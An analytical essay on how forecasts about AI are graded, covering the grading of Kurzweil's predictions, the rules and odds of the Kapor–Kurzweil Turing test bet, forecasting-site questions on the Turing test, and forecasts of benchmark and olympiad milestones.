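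The volunteers had to decide for themselves what words like "many" and "routinely" meant. Armstrong, who printed his instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, told them to imagine how they would have understood the sentence in 1999, and to give no benefit of the doubt where it was ambiguous. A prediction counted only if a person who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. Kurzweil instead asked whether some reasonable interpretation of the sentence fitted the world of 2009. With a word like "common", the two methods can give opposite grades even when graders apply both honestly.

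The graders may also have disagreed about the facts. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that volunteers might not know how widely new products had spread, and that Kurzweil might overestimate it. Armstrong did not test either idea.

The score also depends on how the text is split into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, scoring one out of two. A grader who counts one prediction and requires every part to be right would give zero out of one. One reader who graded some of the predictions this strictly put Kurzweil's success rate at 10 to 20 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent under Armstrong's more lenient method.

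In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, all marked false and all about virtual reality or three-dimensional projection. One was that phone calls "routinely" include high-resolution three-dimensional images projected through eyewear. The volunteers disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

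Both sentences contain a vague word, but only the second produced much disagreement. In 2019 hardly anybody made phone calls with projected images, so the first prediction failed on any reading of "routinely". Many students had computers and some did not, so the verdict on the second depended on what "rarely" meant. Vague wording matters mostly when the world comes close to what the forecaster described, which is also when people most want to know whether the forecast came true. The phrase "pass the Turing test" likewise caused few arguments while every program was as weak as ELIZA.

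Some graders don't choose an interpretation of an unclear prediction. In *Futurist predictions*, a review of several futurists' records, Luu left John Naisbitt's predictions unscored because they were too vague. This is fair to the forecaster, but it also lets forecasters avoid bad scores by writing vaguely.

### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

Kurzweil's defences are common. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and asked many of them to explain their forecasts once the outcomes were known. Those who had been wrong seldom blamed their understanding of the world. Some said that the event had almost happened, or that it would still happen and only the timing was off. Others said that an outside shock had upset a sound forecast, that the conditions they had assumed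 never held, or that they had made the safer mistake. They could also argue that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to blame them.

Each of these may be true in a given case. Tetlock's evidence against them is that experts used them unevenly. Experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had nearly been right, but those whose forecasts had succeeded rarely said they had nearly been wrong. Kurzweil's grades show the same pattern. The two translation apps, part of his case for the phone prediction, came out only months before the end of 2009. If they had come out a year later, he would presumably have graded the prediction "essentially correct" and kept it among his successes. He did not lower the grade of predictions that only just came true in time.

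Kurzweil has already prepared the timing defence for the Turing test. In a film he was making in 2010, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that Kapor would then win the bet, but argued that his vision would still be "essentially correct", because critics like Kapor think such an AI is centuries away, if it happens at all. This is a reasonable comparison between the two men, since a forecast that misses by four years is better than one that misses by a hundred. But "by 2029" would still be false, and it would have misled any reader who had made plans for that year.

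The timing defence becomes reasonable when the forecaster turns it into a new prediction with a date. Armstrong did this for Kurzweil after the 2019 grading. If Kurzweil is ten years too early, most of his predictions for 2019 should hold in 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, most should hold in 2039, forty years after he made them. Anyone can check either claim by grading the same 105 statements again. The check is lenient, though, because many of the statements describe technologies that will stay in use once they arrive, so his score should rise with time under almost any theory.

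Allowing extra time can also make a forecaster look right for the wrong reason. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching would be remote by 2019. It wasn't, but in 2020 the pandemic moved classes online around the world. Someone who allows an extra year could mark the prediction as nearly correct, even though the pandemic, not the computing trend he relied on, caused the change.

### Clarification and redefinition

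Someone has to interpret a vague prediction before it can be graded. Armstrong and Sotala say an assessor may extract a verifiable claim from what a forecaster wrote, but should not strengthen or weaken it to help a favoured argument or harm a disliked one. They cite Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments, whose first tricks are to stretch an opponent's claim until it is easy to refute and to narrow one's own until it is safe. The assessor should first find the most reasonable checkable version of the prediction, then judge whether it is true.

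Armstrong and Sotala's own examples show how hard this is. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. Armstrong and Sotala take from this the prediction that self-reference will be an issue for advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with it somehow. They admit that this is weaker than Lucas's conclusion and more likely to be true. The new prediction is checkable and perhaps useful, but Lucas should get no credit as a forecaster if it comes true, and he should still be judged wrong if somebody builds the machine he called impossible.

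As a further safeguard, Armstrong and colleagues grade each prediction as the forecaster wrote it at the time and ignore later justifications. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, suggested in 1965 that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and later said he had never claimed AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard the later statement, partly because people sincerely misremember their old predictions as more accurate than they were.

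A clarification relies on evidence from before the outcome, such as the forecaster's other writings or how people then used the words, and leaves the prediction about as easy to fail as it was before. Reading Turing's forecast as a win rate of at least 30 per cent is a clarification, since it only restates his 70 per cent from the machine's side. Calling that win rate a pass is a redefinition, because nothing he wrote supports it. Kurzweil's objections to Goostman clarify his 2029 forecast, since he had published the same conditions years earlier. His description of a pass in 2033 as "essentially correct" is a redefinition, even though he announced it in advance, because it makes the 2029 forecast much harder to fail.

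### How much the reading is worth

The Brier score makes it possible to put a number on the damage. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose somebody gave an 85 per cent chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2026. If the person who settles the question rules that it happened, the score is

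(0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225,

which is excellent. If the ruling goes the other way, the score is

(0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225,

which is 32 times as high. A rule of parity in five-minute games gives the first score, thanks to GPT-4.5. A rule that requires a long interview by experts gives the second, unless somebody runs such a test and a machine passes it before the deadline. A rival who said 15 per cent gets the same two scores the other way round, so whoever picks the reading also picks the better forecaster.

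For a stated probability *p*, the difference between the two scores is

*p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − 1.

The difference is zero at 50 per cent, so a forecaster has nothing to gain from arguing about the rules. It rises to 0.70 at 85 per cent and 0.98 at 99 per cent, so the most confident forecasters have the strongest reason to reinterpret a result.

The effect doesn't average out over many predictions if one side does all the interpreting. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions for 2009, but a reader in 1999 who trusted him might have put 85 per cent on every one. By Kurzweil's grades, with 86 per cent of predictions true and the rest counted as false, that reader's average Brier score is about 0.12, where lower is better. By the grades of Armstrong's volunteers, with 42 per cent true, it is about 0.43. A person who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25,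 so whether the reader did much better or much worse than that depends on who graded the predictions.

Loose rules also affect the probability a forecaster should state. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a machine will clearly pass by the deadline, a 30 per cent chance of a disputed result and a 20 per cent chance of a clear failure. She gets the best average score by stating 80 per cent if she expects a disputed result to be counted as a pass, and 50 per cent if she expects it to be counted as a failure. Readers who see only the number can't tell how much of it reflects her view of the machines and how much reflects her view of how a dispute would be settled.

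## Can detailed rules make the test a sound forecasting question?

Several people have tried to write rules that define in advance what counts as a pass, first for a bet and later for forecasting sites and play-money markets. Most of them specified the length of the conversation and the number of judges. They had more trouble deciding who would run the test and what should happen if nobody did.

### The clarity test

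Decision analysts check whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but can't read the questioner's mind. The question passes the clarity test if she could answer it without asking what it means. "Will a computer pass the Turing test by 2029?" fails because she would need to ask which rules apply and whether "by 2029" includes that year. She could answer without clarification if the question were whether at least 15 of the 30 judges at a named event will take a named program for a human.

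The idea belongs to decision analysis, the discipline of making hard choices under uncertainty. Ronald Howard coined the term "decision analysis" in 1964, according to *The Clarity Test*, a tribute to him by the consulting firm SDG. Decision analysts need such a check because they rely on probabilities from experts. A manager who asks an expert for the chance of "strong demand" can't use the answer unless they both mean the same thing by "strong".

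Even a clearly worded question can't be settled unless someone produces the fact that answers it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 14,073 "proto-questions", whose general meaning was clear but which nobody could have settled objectively. Other agents added resolution criteria and removed weak questions and duplicates, leaving 1,499. When a human expert checked 100 of these, three still had to be cancelled because data were missing. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the sources that the question relied on did not publish the figures. According to the paper, about 8 per cent of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus have historically been cancelled.

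Those 1,499 questions covered three months at most, and the answers mostly came from events that would have happened anyway. A question about the Turing test may have to stay usable for decades, and it can't be resolved until someone runs an experiment.

### The rules of the 2002 bet

Kapor and Kurzweil made the most serious early attempt to write detailed rules for the test. In the rules that Kurzweil published in April 2002, a trial has three judges, three human foils and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The judges must not know the foils, personally or by reputation, and every candidate may invent a life story.

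At the end, each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must be labeled human by at least two of the three judges, and its median rank (the middle of its three ranks) must equal or exceed those of at least two foils.

The rank condition protects Kapor against generous judges. Suppose two of the three judges label all four candidates human but rank the computer last. The computer has fooled two judges, but its median rank is 1, the lowest possible. Every foil has a higher median because only the third judge can rank a foil last, so the computer fails.

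Two other clauses do well on the clarity test. Kapor predicted that no computer would have passed "by 2029", and the rules set the deadline at the end of that year. The rules also say that Kapor wins unless a computer passes, so he wins if nobody stages a test.

The rest depends heavily on a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, take two of the seats and together choose a third member to represent the middle ground. The committee picks the judges and foils "using its best judgment" and writes the detailed procedures, including one for breaking its own deadlocks. The rules include the criticism that Turing left open how long the interrogation should last and how sophisticated the judges and foils should be. The rules set the length at two hours but leave the level of sophistication to the committee, which could appoint three AI researchers or three people who have never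 used a chatbot.

One outdated definition requires judges, foils and committee members to be humans whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and it lists using an external computer as an example of enhancement. This sensibly stops foils from looking up answers, but a strict reading in 2026 might also exclude anyone who uses a language model in their daily work.

Kapor and Kurzweil can agree to change the general rules, and the committee can change them if either man is unavailable. In both cases, the existing rules must be inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or in conflict with "Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine". The clairvoyant may know every future conversation, but she could not tell whether the rules conflict with Turing's intent, because scholars still disagree about what he meant the game to show.

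The rules on funding and choosing the machine raise further problems. Kurzweil, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation may call a session at any time, and whoever calls it also selects the computer. A committee member who calls a session before the final one in 2029 must pay for it or raise the funds. The foundation need not run more than two of these early sessions. Taken literally, these rules let Kapor use up both early sessions by paying to test two programs that have no chance of passing. The rules also don't specify who pays for the final session, or which machine takes part if several people want to choose it.

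One trial needs 24 hours from judges and 18 from foils, so three trials need 126 hours. At $50 an hour, that time would cost $6,300, less than a third of the $20,000 stake. Finding somebody to prepare a machine and take responsibility for the event would probably be harder than paying the judges and foils.

### The odds under those rules

Each session must contain "at least three" trials, but the rules define a pass only for a single trial. They don't specify whether the computer has to pass one trial, most of them or all of them.

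This omission makes a large difference. Suppose each judge independently has a chance *p* of labelling the computer human. All three judges do so with probability *p*³, and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The chance of fooling at least two is therefore

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

The table gives this chance for three values of *p*, and the chance of success in a session of three independent trials under each way of combining their results. The calculations leave out the rank condition.

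| Chance of fooling each judge | One trial | At least one of three trials | At least two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

The first row uses the win rate in Turing's forecast. A machine with that rate would probably fail any given trial, but would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least one of three. If it had to pass two, its chance would drop to about one in eight. Early sessions give the machine more attempts, since a failure before 2029 does not end the bet.

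The rank condition can only make a pass harder, so the figures for one trial are upper bounds if the judges are independent. Real judges may not be, because all three question the same computer and may notice the same flaw. If they always agreed, the chance of fooling at least two would be *p*, which is 0.30 instead of 0.22 in the first row and 0.73 instead of 0.82 in the last.

The last row uses GPT-4.5's win rate from San Diego, but that figure comes from five-minute games in which the judge chose between two players. In the bet, a judge labels four candidates one at a time, and the chance of fooling a judge who guesses depends on what the committee tells the judges. If they know that exactly one candidate is a machine, a guessing judge will label the computer human three times in four, and the chance of fooling at least two such judges is 84 per cent. If they don't know how many candidates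 are machines and toss a coin for each one, a judge will label the computer human half the time, and the chance of fooling at least two is 50 per cent.

If no judge can tell the computer from a person, and each judge therefore ranks the four candidates in random order, counting the possible rankings gives the computer a 9 in 16 (56 per cent) chance of meeting the rank condition. If each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, a computer that meets the rank condition has also fooled at least two judges, so 56 per cent is its chance of passing the whole trial. Over three trials, it would have a 92 per cent chance of passing at least one, a 59 per cent chance of passing at least two, and an 18 per cent chance of passing all three. Kapor and Kurzweil could therefore agree completely about the machine and still disagree about who will probably win, if they assumed it had to pass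 different numbers of trials.

### The bet in 2026

The bet still appeared to be open in 2026. A copy of its public record from 12 April, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), shows it running until 2029. The stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. In May, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google* reported that Kurzweil still expected AI to pass the Turing test by 2029 and thought the date might be conservative.

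A month later, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported in The Week that two language models had passed. This doesn't conflict with Kurzweil's forecast, because the San Diego games did not follow the rules of the bet and can't settle it.

The bet may also be settled without a test. A trader on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, thought the most likely ending was for one of the two men to concede. That would cause trouble for forecasters. If Kapor conceded because he thought machines were good enough, a forecast that Kurzweil would win the bet would be correct even though no computer had passed the test. Another trader argued that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as well as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under the rules as written. That argument looks weak after San Diego, where a persona prompt was enough for short games, although two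 hours might require more.

### Questions on the forecasting sites

Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) is about the bet itself. On 9 November 2025, its 525 forecasters together gave an 85 per cent chance. Traders on Manifold were much less confident. In July 2025 they put the chance at 60 per cent in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which counts only the foundation's own test. By 24 November, two markets on the same bet were at 52 and 55 per cent, according to the related markets listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

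The Manifold traders may have thought the machines less likely to pass. They may also have allowed for the possibility that no valid test takes place, in which case Kapor would win. A single percentage doesn't show how much each consideration lowered their estimate.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on the bet, set out different rules in another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). A long test lasts at least two consecutive hours. In an informed test, all judges and foils have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. In an adversarial test, the judges do their best to identify the machine and the foils do their best to prove that they are human. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the foils.

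This answers the usual complaints about short tests and naive judges, but the threshold is lower than it appears. With five foils, the machine only has to seem more human than the least convincing of them. If a judge ranked all six players at random, the machine would come last one time in six, so it would satisfy that judge five times in six. With one foil, it would satisfy a guessing judge only half the time. Barnett's criteria don't fix the number of foils or judges, so an organiser could make the test considerably easier by inviting more foils.

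The question resolves when somebody publishes a credible report of a pass, if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. One pass is enough, however many other machines have failed. If twenty laboratories each ran a test that their machine had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one would report a pass.

In October 2025 the median estimate of 175 forecasters on Barnett's question was 10 May 2029, and it was the same a month later. They put a quarter of the probability after October 2033, so they gave less than a 75 per cent chance of a pass before 2030. The question on the bet, which also involves two-hour interviews, stood at 85 per cent on the same site. Forecasters could defend both numbers by arguing that expert judges are much harder to fool than whomever the bet's committee will appoint. But Barnett's question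 accepts a test by anyone anywhere, while the bet accepts only the foundation's. The two questions also attracted different numbers of forecasters, so the gap may be due more to who answered than to the rules.

### A medal that nobody awards

Other questions relied on the Loebner Prize and its silver medal, offered for fooling half the judges. A Metaculus user opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) in September 2021, nearly two years after the last contest. Five people forecast, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 27 October 2021, presumably because no organiser remained to award the medal.

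A clairvoyant could have answered the question as worded, saying "never" if the contest did not return. But the question writer relied on the contest without checking that it would last or adding a rule for what to do if it didn't.

Metaculus's much more popular question about the first "weakly general AI" uses the same medal as a standard. A single system must pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver and meet three other conditions: a common-sense language test, a mathematics exam and an old Atari game. To resolve the question, somebody therefore has to reconstruct a Loebner test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* uses archived pages to describe how the finals worked up to 2018. Each of four judges questioned four pairs, each with one bot and one human, for 25 minutes per pair. The essay rates the Turing test as the hardest of the four conditions, because a judge who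 finds a weakness can keep probing it.

Even that reconstruction is incomplete, because the archived rules don't show how much the judges knew about the human players, and the last contest, in 2019, had a very different format without judges. As the essay points out, chance also affects the result. A perfect imitation with an even chance of fooling each of four judges would fool fewer than two of them, and so miss the silver medal, 31 per cent of the time. A machine with a 30 per cent chance per judge would win silver 35 per cent of the time, but would fool at least two of the three judges in the bet only 22 per cent of the time. The Metaculus condition requires a system that can "reliably" pass, which suggests more than one successful test but doesn't specify how many.

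A related Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had 791 forecasters. On 24 December 2024 the forecast was 60 per cent, and the question was closed to new forecasts but not yet resolved.

On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus page for the weakly general system listed about 1,800 forecasters and an estimate of 3 September 2027. The forecasters placed a quarter of their probability before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of this must come from people who had not updated old forecasts. Others may have thought that an existing system could already meet the criteria but had not been tested, although the question asks when the system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". They would then be uncertain only about when someone will run a Loebner-style contest.

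The site's question on the first "general AI system" does not use the defunct medal and requires a two-hour adversarial test. According to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, one demonstration is enough if the administrators judge it well designed, and the estimate in February 2026 was April 2033. By 26 October the estimate had moved to 8 November 2030.

### Settling by capability, or by one person's word

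Manifold's *AGI When?* market uses a different condition and resolves to the year in which there is an AI system "capable of passing" a high-quality, adversarial test. The market page refers traders to Barnett's criteria or the rules of the bet, which differ from each other, and describes its own criteria as a draft that may change.

Asking when a machine could pass, whether or not anyone runs a test, creates a worse problem than the one it seems to solve, finding an organiser, because nobody can observe that a machine would have passed. One trader asked how anyone could know that present-day AI wouldn't pass already, and another replied that no tests seemed to be planned. The clairvoyant would need to know which hypothetical judges and foils to imagine before she could give a year.

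The opposite solution is to let one named person decide. For 2025, Rob Toews predicted in Forbes that an AI system would pass a "Turing test for speech". The creator of Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* promised to follow Toews's verdict in his end-of-year article, even if everybody else disagreed. This question passes the clarity test, because a clairvoyant could answer it by reading the article. On 24 November 2025 traders put the chance at 76 per cent, but on 15 December the market resolved No. Their November forecast would have a Brier score of 0.76², or 0.58, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. The traders had to predict both the state of speech technology and Toews's verdict, and they may have been wrong about only one of these.

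### One headline, several questions

These are the most recent estimates for the questions about the test, with the date of each copy.

| Question | Site | Estimate | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer passes under the rules of the bet before 2030 | Metaculus | 85% | 9 November 2025 |
| The same | Manifold | 52% and 55% | 24 November 2025 |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | Metaculus | 10 May 2029 | 17 November 2025 |
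| AI capable of a high-quality test | Manifold | 2046 | 9 May 2026 |
| Weakly general AI, including a Loebner-type test | Metaculus | 3 September 2027 | 26 October 2026 |
| General AI, including a two-hour test | Metaculus | 8 November 2030 | 26 October 2026 |

A journalist could write "Forecasters expect AI to pass the Turing test by ..." with dates almost twenty years apart, depending on which row they used. Readers rarely see the conditions. The Decoder reported an estimate of January 2026 for the weakly general system under the headline *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, although the article itself explained the conditions. The estimate moved later in the following years, and in June 2026 Metaculus showed it at 23 June 2028, nearly ten months later than the October figure.

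The year 2046 in the table is Manifold's headline figure. It is a mean over all the years that traders bet on, though most readers would expect a median. At one time the page showed "2031 expected", while a trader who added up the probabilities got 62 per cent for the years 2025 to 2029. Late years pull a mean upwards, so if traders move a tenth of their probability from 2029 to 2049, the headline rises by two years even if the median stays the same. The same market's headline rose from 2036 in early March 2026 to 2046 two months later. No obvious event in those two months would explain a ten-year delay, so something in the market itself probably caused much of the jump.

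Forecasters may also skip the conditions. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people believe language models have passed the Turing test and others believe they haven't, which suggests that people bring different tests to the same two words. Suppose half of the forecasters on a question picture an easy test and give 99 per cent, while the other half picture a hard one and give 30 per cent. The mean is

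(99 + 30) / 2 = 64.5 per cent.

Nobody in the group believes this mean, and it is not a good estimate for either test. If the hard rules apply and no machine passes, the mean would have a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for the people who had read the rules.

A change in the mix of readers can move the headline forecast even if nobody learns anything about AI. If 80 per cent of forecasters picture the easy test, the mean rises to 85.2 per cent, almost exactly the Metaculus figure for the bet. There is no evidence that the Metaculus figure arose this way. The question links to the rules, and a crowd that had read them carefully could produce the same number. A median is even more sensitive to the mix. Among 100 such forecasters, it falls from 99 per cent to 30 per cent when the number picturing the easy test drops from 51 to 49. A site that suspects confusion can chart the individual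 forecasts and look for two separate clusters.

Better rules don't remove the problem, because they give people more small print to skip. The question's title can help by including the most important condition. For example, "Will a computer win at least 94 of 200 two-hour games?" is a clumsy title, but it makes clear that the question isn't about five-minute chats.

### A question that meets the clarity test

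This is one of many possible rewrites of "A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", and it tries to specify in advance everything that the earlier attempts left to somebody's discretion.

> Will a computer program win at least 94 of 200 two-hour games against human players in 2029?
>
> **Organiser and funding.** The Long Now Foundation runs the games. The forecasting site that publishes this question pays for them, and deposits $150,000 with the foundation before opening the question.
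>
> **The program.** The first twenty people or companies to apply by 31 March 2029 may each enter one program, with any prompt. The organiser plays 40 five-minute games with each program, and the one with the most wins goes forward. If programs tie, the earliest applicant's goes forward. These games don't count towards the 200. If nobody applies, the organiser enters a program of its choice.
>
> **The games.** A judge exchanges typed messages with the program and one human for two hours, and must then answer "Which one is the human?" The organiser draws judges and human players at random from paid adult volunteers who are fluent in English, and pairs strangers. Nobody plays twice in the 200 games, and nobody may use an AI system for help. Judges earn $100 for a correct answer, and human players earn $100 if the judge picks them. If the program breaks down, it loses the game. If a person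 leaves early, the organiser replays the game with new people.
>
> **Resolution.** All 200 games take place between 1 June and 31 December 2029. The question resolves Yes if the organiser's first published count is 94 wins or more, and No if it is 93 or fewer. If the organiser has not published a count for 200 completed games by 31 March 2030, for any reason, the site cancels the question and scores nobody.

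The draft works only if the foundation agrees in writing before the question opens. Another organisation could replace the foundation, but the question has to name that organisation.

The threshold of 94 wins in 200 games comes from setting a margin of ten percentage points below parity, at a win rate of 40 per cent. A program that wins 94 games has an observed win rate of 47 per cent, and the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is just above 40 per cent. A program with a true win rate of 40 per cent would reach 94 wins about 3 per cent of the time, while one that matched its human rivals would do so about 82 per cent of the time. Playing 400 games, with a threshold of 180 wins, would raise the 82 per cent chance to about 98 per cent at roughly twice the cost.

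The 200 games take 800 hours of human time, which costs $40,000 at $50 an hour. Bonuses add at most another $40,000, and the qualifying games cost less than $7,000 even with twenty entrants. The rest of the deposit covers administration. The site has to put up the money first because forecasters would otherwise be predicting, in part, whether someone will donate it later.

The cancellation clause is the most debatable choice. Under the rules of the bet, the machine counts as having failed if no test is held. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 per cent chance that the organiser completes the games, and a 70 per cent chance that the program wins enough of them if so. If the question resolves No when the games are not completed, she should state 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, and readers would probably take her for a sceptic about AI. She should state 70 per cent if the question is cancelled instead,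 and the site can ask separately whether the organiser will publish a count. But with cancellation, forecasters may wait years for a score and never get one.

Some vague words remain, such as "fluent", but they no longer affect the resolution, which depends only on a published number. This protects the question from later arguments about the rules, but it also means accepting the foundation's result even if the test is badly run. Results from other tests don't count. If a laboratory stages a longer and better test in 2028 and a machine passes it, the question stays open until the foundation has counted its own games.

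## Have forecasts of concrete milestones done better?

Forecasts of concrete milestones have been much easier to settle than forecasts about the Turing test, but many have still been wrong. A concrete milestone is a specific achievement that anyone can check, such as a score on a named test by a named date. If somebody predicts that the best AI system will score 13 per cent on a mathematics test next June and it scores 50 per cent, everyone can agree that the forecast was far too low.

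### Mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes on the forecasting site Hypermind for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). The two best known were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The first forecasts were for scores as of 30 June 2022.

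| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Recognising images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

In the workshop talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) said that progress on the MATH benchmark was much faster than predicted. The best score had been about 7 per cent. Forecasters predicted that it would reach 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022 and did not expect it to pass 50 per cent until 2025. Google's language model Minerva passed 50 per cent three years early, and Google published the result on the day the 12.7 per cent forecast came due. If Google had published a day later, that forecast would have been recorded as slightly too high.

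The forecasters also gave a 90 per cent confidence range for each result. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside their ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more misses would happen only about one time in twenty. But progress in language models raised both scores, so the two misses are not entirely separate errors.

Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, soon after the surprise, and they did much better. Steinhardt (2023) checked them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in*. The best MATH score, 69.6 per cent, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score was at the 66th, both close to the middle of what he had expected. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had a month's more information than either, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

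Even these questions had a gap in their rules. Shortly after the 2023 forecasts closed, GPT-4 scored 84.3 per cent on MATH with the help of a tool that runs code. Readers of Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether this counted. The contests that supplied the benchmark's problems ban calculators, and a comment under one Metaculus question had excluded them since early 2022. Steinhardt's question apparently didn't mention calculators.

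### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", generalists who had forecast well on earlier questions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes. One was that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils. AI systems did this in July 2025.

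| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the AI experts both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55 per cent, although Minerva reached 50 per cent at about that time. Steinhardt thinks they failed to anticipate Minerva, while some of the AI experts may have known of it when they answered.

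Experts had an advantage in AI, but over all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. The median expert expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

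Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast but still did not beat the trend rule.

### The argument over the gold medal

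Two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already disagreed about the olympiad in November 2021. Their larger disagreement was about whether AI would advance gradually, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%".

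In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Wei said the model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the human contestants, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

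Brier scores, where lower is better, make the forecasts easy to compare.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | 0.71 or lower |

A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, but that comparison is harsh, because events with an 8 per cent chance should happen eight times in a hundred, and this may have been one of those times. A single result is better evidence of which forecaster to trust. Yudkowsky gave the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by at least two to one. A reader who had trusted Christiano four times as much should still favour him, unless Yudkowsky's probability was well above 16 per cent.

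Olympiads have published problems and medal thresholds, but people still argued about the wording of forecasts about them. Yudkowsky had said he would stand by his probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which could be shown, for example, on past problems that the system had not trained on. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked people to use his version, which required an AI built before the olympiad to be able to get a gold. He argued that this was more precise and avoided judgement calls about what a system had seen in training. A system finished in October 2025, after that year's olympiad, could have satisfied Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

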